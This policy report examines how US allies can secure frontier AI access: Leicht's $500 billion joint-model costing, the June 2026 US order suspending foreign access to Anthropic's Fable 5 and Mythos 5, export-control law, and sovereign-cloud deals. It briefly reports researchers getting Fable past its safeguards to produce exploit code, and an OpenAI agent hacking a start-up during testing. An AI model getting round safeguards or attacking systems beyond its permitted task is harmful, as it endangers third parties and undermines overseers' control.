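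These projects have produced shared datasets, trained staff and better coverage of small languages. They still lag far behind the frontier, in large part because their budgets are small. OpenEuroLLM's budget is about one-eightieth of what the Korean government alone plans to put into its frontier project, and it is split among 20 organisations.

### The $500 billion version

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has costed a joint project that would aim for the frontier itself. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, wrote just after the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models. He estimates about $500 billion over four years:

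| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Rented chips and existing supercomputers for the early months | $25 billion |
| Buying companies such as Mistral, or the useful parts of them | $25 billion |
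| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht presents these figures as educated guesses, and some look high. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, his five to six gigawatts would cost $190 billion to $230 billion. He budgets more because the coalition would be an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market. His $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff is over $3 million per person per year, nearly ten times Anson Ho's estimate for a junior researcher at a leading American laboratory. Halving the staff bill would cut the total by only 6 or 7 per cent, so the total depends mainly on the chips.

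Other evidence suggests the total may be too low. Nolan reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That includes serving paying customers as well as research, and the joint project could largely avoid serving customers in its first years. In June 2026 Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. At that rate, the price had reached about $600 billion by December.

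Leicht proposes a core of the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. A few exceptional researchers would run the project like a private laboratory, while a senior official from each member country dealt with the governments. The members would own it jointly, as European states once owned Airbus, and rules against withdrawing their stake early would discourage them from leaving. If everything goes well, he expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and a frontier model about two years after launch.

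Leicht thinks that the G7 without the United States, together with partners, could afford to train a model from scratch. He doubts that they will, mainly for financial and political reasons. A finance ministry would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no obvious way to earn the money back. Voters may come to dislike AI while their governments are paying for it. Once the model existed, the project would need customers, perhaps with governments pushing their own companies to buy from it.

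American opposition is a bigger obstacle. The project would need Nvidia's chips and, at first, American AI agents to write its code, and Washington could withhold both. It could also threaten to cut intelligence sharing, or offer one member a generous private deal to leave. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to restrict its own exports, such as the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines, so that Nvidia lobbies the American government to keep selling. He calls this highly risky, since allies could otherwise use that leverage to negotiate access. He also doesn't expect South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need, to be a reliable member.

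### The cheaper version

A more modest proposal is for allies to share an open model that stays a step or two behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy for smaller states includes pooled regional capability. South Korea's new project gives an idea of the cost, at about $7 billion with matching private money, or 1.4 per cent of Leicht's figure. Chinese companies behind the frontier spent even less in 2025. Their accounts imply annual spending of about $420 million at MiniMax and about $620 million at Z.ai. Both have grown since, and both could build on the open work of other Chinese laboratories.

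Leicht rejects training a model from scratch as a state project. If Washington restricts access to the best models and they decide economic and military contests, a model several months behind won't help allies. If Washington doesn't restrict access, allies can buy better models than they could build. Restricting access would also make the frontier harder to follow, because outsiders couldn't distil from its models or even see what they do. Leicht would still encourage private companies to try, and accepts that a model behind the frontier weakens American developers' bargaining position and lets governments adapt models to secret data.

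The dilemma leaves out the intermediate cases, which are the ones that have happened. The June order interrupted access for a limited time, and Beijing's draft controls could reduce the supply of open weights without ending it. Under such partial disruptions, a ministry needs a model that keeps improving after one supplier withdraws, and for most of its work that model can be a year old. Leicht's argument holds for cyber defence but is weak for translation, tax administration or running a hospital.

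A more awkward objection is that, as long as Moonshot and other Chinese labs keep publishing their models, a shared allied model would probably be worse than one its members could download for free, as the Korean models were in August. The members would be paying for a trained team and a model whose data they can inspect, as insurance in case the releases stop. They can't wait until then to start, since a new team would need years to match the models already released.

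South Korea began with five teams, and its officials and companies came to agree that they could keep up only by concentrating resources. A joint project would also have to choose whether to concentrate resources, with finance ministries from several countries involved. Each would want laboratories and data centres at home, but a large training run works best on one machine with one team in charge, and most of the countries paying for it would have neither the machine nor the team.

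## Remote access to closed models and the June 2026 cut-off

Until a national or shared model is ready, a country that wants the strongest AI has to rent access to it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of the strongest models, and for eighteen days nobody could use the publicly available one.

### What a customer holds

A customer of a closed model has an account, a contract and whatever it has built around the service, but no part of the model itself. A hospital group, for instance, may have written hundreds of prompts, connected the model to its records system and collected tests for judging its answers. If the service ends, the group keeps this work, but its staff have to adjust the prompts for a replacement model and run the tests again.

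The contract offers limited protection. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives*, written before the June order, that ordinary API contracts and consumer subscriptions are too unreliable for something a country depends on. Buyers usually can't enforce the conditions of access, and the sellers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and products. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June, for example, it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A ministry with stricter data rules would have had to decline the model.

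The developer can end the service by retiring a model or closing an account. If the customer buys through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that company can end it too. Their home government can order either company to stop providing it.

Some customers don't know which model they are using. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for software that automatically switches to a supplier's newest model. Such software could have sent requests to Fable without anyone in the company choosing it.

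### From fifteen countries to none

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Glasswing had begun in April with about 50 partners and an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

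Access was expanding just before the order. On 2 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new partners came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications. The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to get access too.

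The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could receive either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

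In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a third letter, dated 30 June, in which Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

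| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released worldwide | Open to a small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Off for everyone | Open to approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Open to approved American organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

Fable came back slightly changed, with a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that Anthropic had worked on with the government while Fable was off. Ordinary customers had no say in this change. The classifier blocks the technique that had alarmed officials in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

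### Why Washington acted

The American security concern was serious. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who got past them might have a powerful hacking tool. Amazon researchers reported that they had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

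Officials also thought that Anthropic had handled the report badly. One told Fox Business that the company's response had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, was responsible for the assessment work.

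Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it said CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

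Even if Anthropic is right about that report, officials had some reason to pause the release. Three days after the launch, nobody could be sure how far the problem went. One way past the safeguards suggests there may be others, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats them broadly.

The form of the order is harder to defend. A ban on foreigners doesn't stop an American criminal from using the same technique. A flaw in Fable's safeguards also had little bearing on the vetted Mythos partners, who were supposed to have the abilities those safeguards block. Washington's concern about these partners was that the model might reach hostile governments through them. Yet Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, while foreign defenders were still waiting for Mythos.

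### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments. Kessler said BIS also doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

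Lawyers thought this use of the rules was new, and several doubted that it was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which implies that BIS didn't already have it. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to cover every foreigner.

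The rule for foreigners inside the United States raises a separate difficulty, because it treats releasing technology or source code to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question is not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay responds that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule.

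Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. The June letter, however, restricted the models, not particular answers.

These objections did little to help customers in June. Anthropic disputed the order but complied the same day. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. Lawsuits take months, so the government can interrupt access for several weeks even on a weak legal theory. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

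### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted restrictions without receiving an order. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the government's first such request before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI announced a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it hoped to make the model generally available within weeks.

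Accounts differ on how voluntary OpenAI's limits were. An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its limits as voluntary, unlike the order to Anthropic. Winter-Levy writes that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company and later lifted the restrictions. At the House hearing, Kessler warned that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the voluntary route, a threat that can give a request much the same effect as an order.

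In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to a reprint of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If CNBC's sources are right, a foreign bank or power company that wants early access to a model has to satisfy the American government as well as the developer.

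### What allies lost and how governments reacted

Users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. The damage was probably small for most offices, because few customers could have come to depend on Fable in the three days since its release, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Cyber defenders lost more. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but the extent is hard to judge because Anthropic had declined to name the new Glasswing partners.

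The Trump administration did not present the order as a mistake. On 16 June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the other G7 members would not get the models. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the administration judges partners by how they help the United States win the AI race and criticises Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. NATO members were still discussing access informally at their July summit, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

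Some of the strongest public criticism came from Congress, where Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. After an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing, a Republican and a Democrat later introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A law might make shutdowns more predictable, but it would also strengthen the legal authority to order them. Rasser argues for something between inaction and a complete shutdown in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (War on the Rocks, 2026).

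### Britain loses and regains early access

Britain was the next ally to lose access. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first because "they're American companies". Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

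The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports. News of the reversal comes from a Telegraph report, and neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented on it, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

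Britain lost early access because of a request that had no legal force, even though it was a close ally and the developers had found its testing institute useful. Its influence brought the access back, but a smaller country without such an institute would have had less to offer. Access has since widened to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, who can apply for the latest version through Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* programmes.

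### How much to conclude from June

The June order is weak evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce an ally. It singled out no country, it shut out Americans too, and the government lifted it within three weeks. Commerce was reacting to a report about a particular model and made no demands of foreign governments. American companies also have a strong interest in avoiding a repeat, since every interruption gives foreign customers a reason to leave.

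The June 2026 cut-off is much stronger evidence of what Washington can do. A single letter, issued with no public process, ended foreign access the same day, with no exemption for treaty allies. Approved American organisations were the first to regain access, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time".

American users also lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record which of their users are foreign nationals and to review what those users can access. If developers and their customers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners. That would cause less disruption at home, and the government would be under less pressure to lift the order.

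Allies should expect further delays when new models come out. The order on Fable and Mythos, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the September request all concerned the newest models, and the administration relaxed each of them within weeks or months. The closed frontier has recently gained about 2.4 points a month on Epoch AI's index, so a three-week delay leaves a country less than two points behind. A tax office would hardly notice that gap, but a team defending a power grid might if American organisations were already fixing weaknesses that the team couldn't yet find.

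### What a contract can guarantee

Leicht divides the risks of importing AI into three levels, each with its own remedy. A supplier may raise its prices or offer worse terms, and a customer can protect itself by being able to switch suppliers. A supplier short of chips may ration foreign customers, so a country should buy from providers in several places or build some computing capacity at home. A supplier or its government may also cut the country off completely. For that case, Leicht recommends secure national infrastructure for the most sensitive work and a weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback.

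To manage these risks, Leicht proposed framework agreements between governments and major developers. A government would negotiate its own access and set guarantees and conditions for its companies' contracts. He thought the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal came closest to this, but it had already stalled when he wrote. He called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would damage the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The June order came anyway, as a security measure aimed at a model, so the fear of lost credibility is a weaker protection than it seemed.

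A contract can't require a developer to break American law, but a good one could require notice where the law allows it, refunds, help with moving to another service, and continued access to an older model that the order doesn't cover. That last term would have been useful in June, because Opus 4.8 remained available.

Only the American government can promise not to issue such an order. An executive promise would last only as long as the administration wanted it to. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to withdraw, but would almost certainly have an exception for national security, the reason given for the June order. An ally could realistically win, at most, procedural protections such as advance consultation, a deadline for review and an automatic exemption for vetted defenders. These would not have prevented the June order, but they could have restored access for allied Glasswing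 partners as early as for American ones.

### Why a second American supplier isn't enough

Buying from several companies protects a customer well against the failure of one of them. It protects much less against a decision that affects them all. Suppose each of n suppliers has a chance p of failing for its own reasons in a given year, and their government has a chance q of restricting all of them at once. The chance of losing every supplier is

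q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

If p is 10 per cent and q is 5 per cent, a customer with one supplier has a 14.5 per cent chance of losing its service. A second supplier cuts that to about 6 per cent, and a third only to 5.1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the customer's risk can't fall below q however many American suppliers it adds.

The situation in late June was close to this case. Fable was unavailable while OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to selected partners, so most foreign customers could get neither company's newest model. They could still use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which made the restriction tolerable.

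Using a supplier under another government, or keeping a saved copy of an open-weight model, reduces the risk further, but the replacement model would be weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing a single model takes six months, so a ministry should probably connect its second model in advance and send it some real work every week to make sure it works when needed.

### Leverage from the supply chain

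In June, Washington used a kind of power that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in a 2019 article on "weaponised interdependence". International networks, such as those for bank payments or internet traffic, often run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of these points, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). In AI, the American developers are the central point, and Washington exercised its authority over them through the BIS letter.

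Some allies control chokepoints of their own. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. South Korea has a similar position in memory chips. Winter-Levy advises countries to hold a chokepoint in the hope that Washington would then be reluctant to cut them off.

This leverage works slowly. A customer notices the loss of a model within minutes, but a chip factory that receives no new machines can keep using the ones it has. ASML could cause trouble sooner by refusing to service installed machines, but that would first hurt chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which had no part in the American decision. Washington could also retaliate against ASML, because the machines contain American components. A Dutch threat would have done little to end an eighteen-day interruption, but it might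 discourage a long one, particularly if Washington knew about it beforehand and other allies supported it. Most countries have no comparable leverage and would need an ally's help.

### Pax Silica and managed dependence

Some governments hope to secure their place by tying themselves more closely to the American supply chain. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on protecting the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs to AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign. The declaration is political and gives signatories no enforceable right to a model.

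In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which summarises a Financial Times report. As described there, the agreement is meant to protect technology from China rather than guarantee allies access to it. A partner that helps may still earn goodwill, which seems to have mattered in Britain's case.

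*Sovereignty through managed dependence*, from the United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, offers Australia a strategy that assumes the country will depend on others for frontier AI. Managing that dependence suits most allies, since they can't build a frontier model and would lose a good deal by refusing to use one. The strategy's value depends on the terms a government obtains, and the available remedies bind different parties.

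| Remedy | Whom it binds | Effect in a case like June's |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a developer | The developer, within American law | Could secure refunds and an older model |
| Promise from the US administration | Nobody for long, as the administration can withdraw it | Could speed up an exemption |
| Treaty or American statute | The US government, probably with a security exception | Could set deadlines and require consultation |
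| Second American supplier | That supplier, within American law | Provides a substitute unless the order covers both |
| Foreign supplier or saved open model | The supplier's own government has the power to interfere, except with a saved copy | Keeps a weaker service running |
| Supply-chain leverage | Nobody | Might deter a long cut-off |
| Pax Silica | Its signatories, politically | Gives no right of access |

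None of these would have kept Fable running for foreign users on the evening of 12 June. Allies can shorten an interruption by negotiating beforehand and soften it with a tested substitute. To keep using the same closed model, they would need a copy on machines that the developer can't switch off, which requires a different kind of agreement.

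## Licensed copies, sovereign clouds and joint ventures

Since August 2025, Google has offered governments and companies licensed copies of its closed Gemini models to run in their own buildings, on servers with no connection to Google. Under other agreements, a local operator runs an American cloud, an ally builds a data centre jointly with American companies, or a foreign developer helps make a national model. All of these arrangements put more in the ally's country than an account with an American company does, but they may not make the ally less dependent. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereignty in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They concluded that the offers often change the form of a country's dependence on those companies without ending it. Their institute at Stanford has taken money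 from four of the five, so they had no obvious reason to judge the offers harshly.

### A closed model on the customer's own servers

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud software that runs on machines on the customer's premises. Shirodkar, who heads that business, writes in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises* that Gemini runs on Nvidia Blackwell systems, which customers can buy from Google or through their usual channels. An installation can range from one server to hundreds of racks. In the connected edition, Google manages the software remotely. The air-gapped edition has no link to Google or the internet, so staff have to carry each update in. Google's announcement of general availability covered only the air-gapped edition, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Early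 customers included three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud*.

The weights are then inside the ministry's building, but the ministry doesn't control them as it would control the Kimi K3 file. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can keep a model encrypted even while it runs, so a developer can install a closed model without giving the customer a file to copy. The customer can use the model on that machine as much as the hardware allows, but can't inspect it or move it elsewhere, and can train it only with tools the developer supplies.

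Google says it can't shut down the air-gapped edition remotely, according to IT Brief Australia, which is easy to believe because the system has no outside connection. But a disconnected machine can still stop working if its software checks for a licence that has expired, so buyers should ask what happens when the contract ends.

The US government would have a stronger legal basis for stopping the next delivery than it had for the June order, because sending a copy of the weights to Singapore is clearly an export. An order could therefore block new versions, but it could hardly retrieve the one already installed.

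If deliveries of new versions stopped, the best free open-weight model would probably overtake a licensed copy within months. Open models trail the frontier by about three months by Raschka's count and by eight to ten months on private tests. This estimate assumes that the copy was at the frontier when deliveries stopped and that open developers kept publishing. A ministry that avoided Chinese models would keep its advantage a little longer.

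### American clouds under local operators

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service whose provider promises to keep the data, and sometimes the running of the service, under a particular country's control. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the American offers by who operates them. In the loosest kind, the American company runs everything and adds software controls that keep data in the country. In a stricter kind, a local company runs the American company's technology. In the strictest, the system is disconnected, as with air-gapped Gemini.

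The most developed example of local operation is S3NS, a French company that runs on Google Cloud's technology and is controlled by Thales, a defence and cybersecurity group. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awarded it the SecNumCloud qualification on 17 December 2025, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Thales calls the autonomous operation of a Google Cloud region a world first. Qualified providers must meet technical, ownership and legal conditions meant to put sensitive data beyond the reach of foreign law. Among other conditions, no single foreign shareholder may hold more than 24 per cent of the capital or votes, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house.

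S3NS keeps its machines separate from Google's worldwide network and employs only French nationals, according to Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*. Every software update first goes to a staging area that Thales controls, so S3NS can refuse a Google update, but it can't write updates itself. New services take longer. According to Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty*, Google delivers a service to S3NS's machines, S3NS trains its staff and assesses the security, and ANSSI then has to approve it. S3NS plans 18 months ahead and revises the plan with Google every six months.

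This care delays the newest technology, and the delay matters most for AI. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* acknowledged that S3NS was still preparing its generative AI services when it qualified. S3NS planned its next group of services for the first half of 2026. Those that Futurum Group names are databases, computing and security tools, with no language model. A French ministry that moved to S3NS at the start of the year therefore had to get its chatbot from another provider.

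Scaleway's *SecNumCloud* makes the main case against such clouds. Scaleway sells a competing French cloud, but its argument is sound. The qualification protects customers from a foreign company locking them out, but it doesn't govern which software the provider uses. If another government cut off updates, S3NS would keep running and slowly get worse, because it couldn't fix flaws in Google's software. The software company Abilian likewise judges, with low confidence, that S3NS could run for a time on the last version it had licensed.

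Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, is a similar project on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In Germany, the SAP subsidiary Delos runs Microsoft's cloud software for public offices, and SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that they would offer OpenAI's models on it in 2026. A German office would get that service from a German company, but would depend on OpenAI for the model, Microsoft for the cloud software and probably Nvidia for the chips.

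### Data access under the CLOUD Act

Many governments buy sovereign clouds because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data. The act covers data in a company's "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored, so it applies to a data centre that Microsoft runs in Frankfurt as much as to one in Virginia. S3NS is supposed to escape the act because Google has no control over the customers' files. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate machines and only EU-resident staff, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower.

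Chatham House reports growing concern about the act, even among close allies. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 paper that Canada's data sovereignty is at risk if another country claims legal control over data stored there.

Microsoft lets customers encrypt their stored files and keep the keys, so the company has only scrambled data to hand over. This works less well for AI, because a model has to process a question in plain text to answer it. Customers also need chips that hide the text from the cloud operator while the model runs.

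The CLOUD Act gives investigators access to data, but the power to cut off a service comes from export controls and sanctions. A country can therefore protect its files from foreign access and still be vulnerable to a cut-off. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues read that promise as an admission that such an order is possible. The promise would have been little use against the June order, which took effect long before any court could rule on it.

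### The Emirati campus

The largest joint data centre outside the United States and China is under construction in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for a five-gigawatt campus, which the Emirati technology company G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) states that the computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are very large cloud companies) and that the two governments will tighten checks on who uses it.

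The campus's first project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate, using Nvidia chips and Cisco networks, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. It will cost $30 billion. In return for chips and other technology, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The ban on Chinese ties evidently didn't cover downloaded models, since an Emirati university released one built on Alibaba's Qwen four months after the deal.

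The American government first licensed the sale of several billion dollars' worth of the chips to American customers, including Oracle, for use in the Emirates, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 itself buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

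Those 35,000 chips are the part of the deal most likely to survive a dispute with Washington. At 1.8 kilowatts each, they would draw 63 megawatts, less than a third of the first 200-megawatt phase. They could run about 2.6 million long agent sessions a day at the speed SemiAnalysis measured, roughly one for every four people in the UAE. If OpenAI left, G42 could use them for open-weight or Emirati models. The chips that American companies own would be harder to use, even though they are also in the UAE.

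By late 2026 the campus had buildings but no working service. The builders missed the completion target that Kamel (2025) reported in December 2025 in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, G42's data-centre company finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts around the start of December 2026 and was about to begin commissioning, the testing that comes before customers can use a site. The first phase is 4 per cent of the planned five gigawatts.

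The war with Iran explains some of the difficulty. Iran attacked its Gulf neighbours after American and Israeli air strikes, and in March its missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. After the March strikes, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates was revising it, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 said that work was going as planned. A small country that hosts its AI at home is less likely to have its access cut off from abroad, but its data centres are more exposed to attack by a hostile neighbour, so it may want a second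 copy in another country.

### Saudi Arabia's looser bargain

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received the same allowance of 35,000 chips on the same day. It had announced plans to acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips and to build data centres with Elon Musk's company xAI, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*. The licence covers about 6 per cent of the chips it planned to acquire.

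In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain planned more than six gigawatts of capacity, said it was on schedule, and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At the Emirati price of $30 billion a gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost $180 billion.

Riyadh seems to have given up less than Abu Dhabi. Both countries' agreements contain terms against passing sensitive technology to America's adversaries, according to people familiar with them cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. But Chatham House finds that Huawei's cloud business supports government services in Saudi Arabia. This gives the kingdom a second supplier and may make American officials slower to approve further chips.

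### A sales venture in Japan and a model in Kazakhstan

Some joint ventures own very little technology. SoftBank, the Japanese investment and telecoms group, and OpenAI each hold half of SB OAI Japan, which they set up in November 2025 to sell a customised service to Japanese companies. The venture's staff can learn to fit AI agents into a large company's systems, a skill they could use with another model. But OpenAI keeps the weights, and the venture would have nothing to sell without them. OpenAI is open about this, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that it offers countries adapted access and local hosting but doesn't aim to help them own their models.

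Kazakhstan got much more from China's 01.AI, which helped to build its national model, AlemLLM, reportedly from an unpublished base model. Astana Hub, the state-backed technology park behind AlemLLM, has put the weights on Hugging Face, so neither 01.AI nor Beijing can withdraw it. Working beside engineers who had trained a large model is also the kind of contact that Collins found essential for building lasers. It is hard to say how much the Kazakh team learned, since 01.AI had probably done the pretraining before the project began.

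Kazakhstan would have trouble updating its model because the base is unpublished and it would have to ask 01.AI for a newer version. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in early 2025 that the company would stop training the largest models. China's draft export rules could also require a licence for such a private transfer. American controls have affected Kazakhstan too, with restrictions on Nvidia chips delaying its first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The easiest solution would be to move its Kazakh-language data and tests to an openly published base.

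### One month and one year later

The table compares the four kinds of arrangement, with one example of each. The last two rows are estimates because none of these suppliers has yet cut off its partner.

| | Gemini on isolated servers | S3NS | Stargate UAE | AlemLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware | The customer | S3NS | G42 builds the site; American companies and G42 both have licences to buy chips | Kazakhstan, using American chips |
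| Who holds the weights | The file is on site, but Google controls it | No generative AI at qualification | OpenAI | Kazakhstan, and anyone who downloads them |
| Who controls updates | Google writes them and the customer installs them | Google writes them and S3NS can refuse them | OpenAI and Oracle | Kazakhstan |
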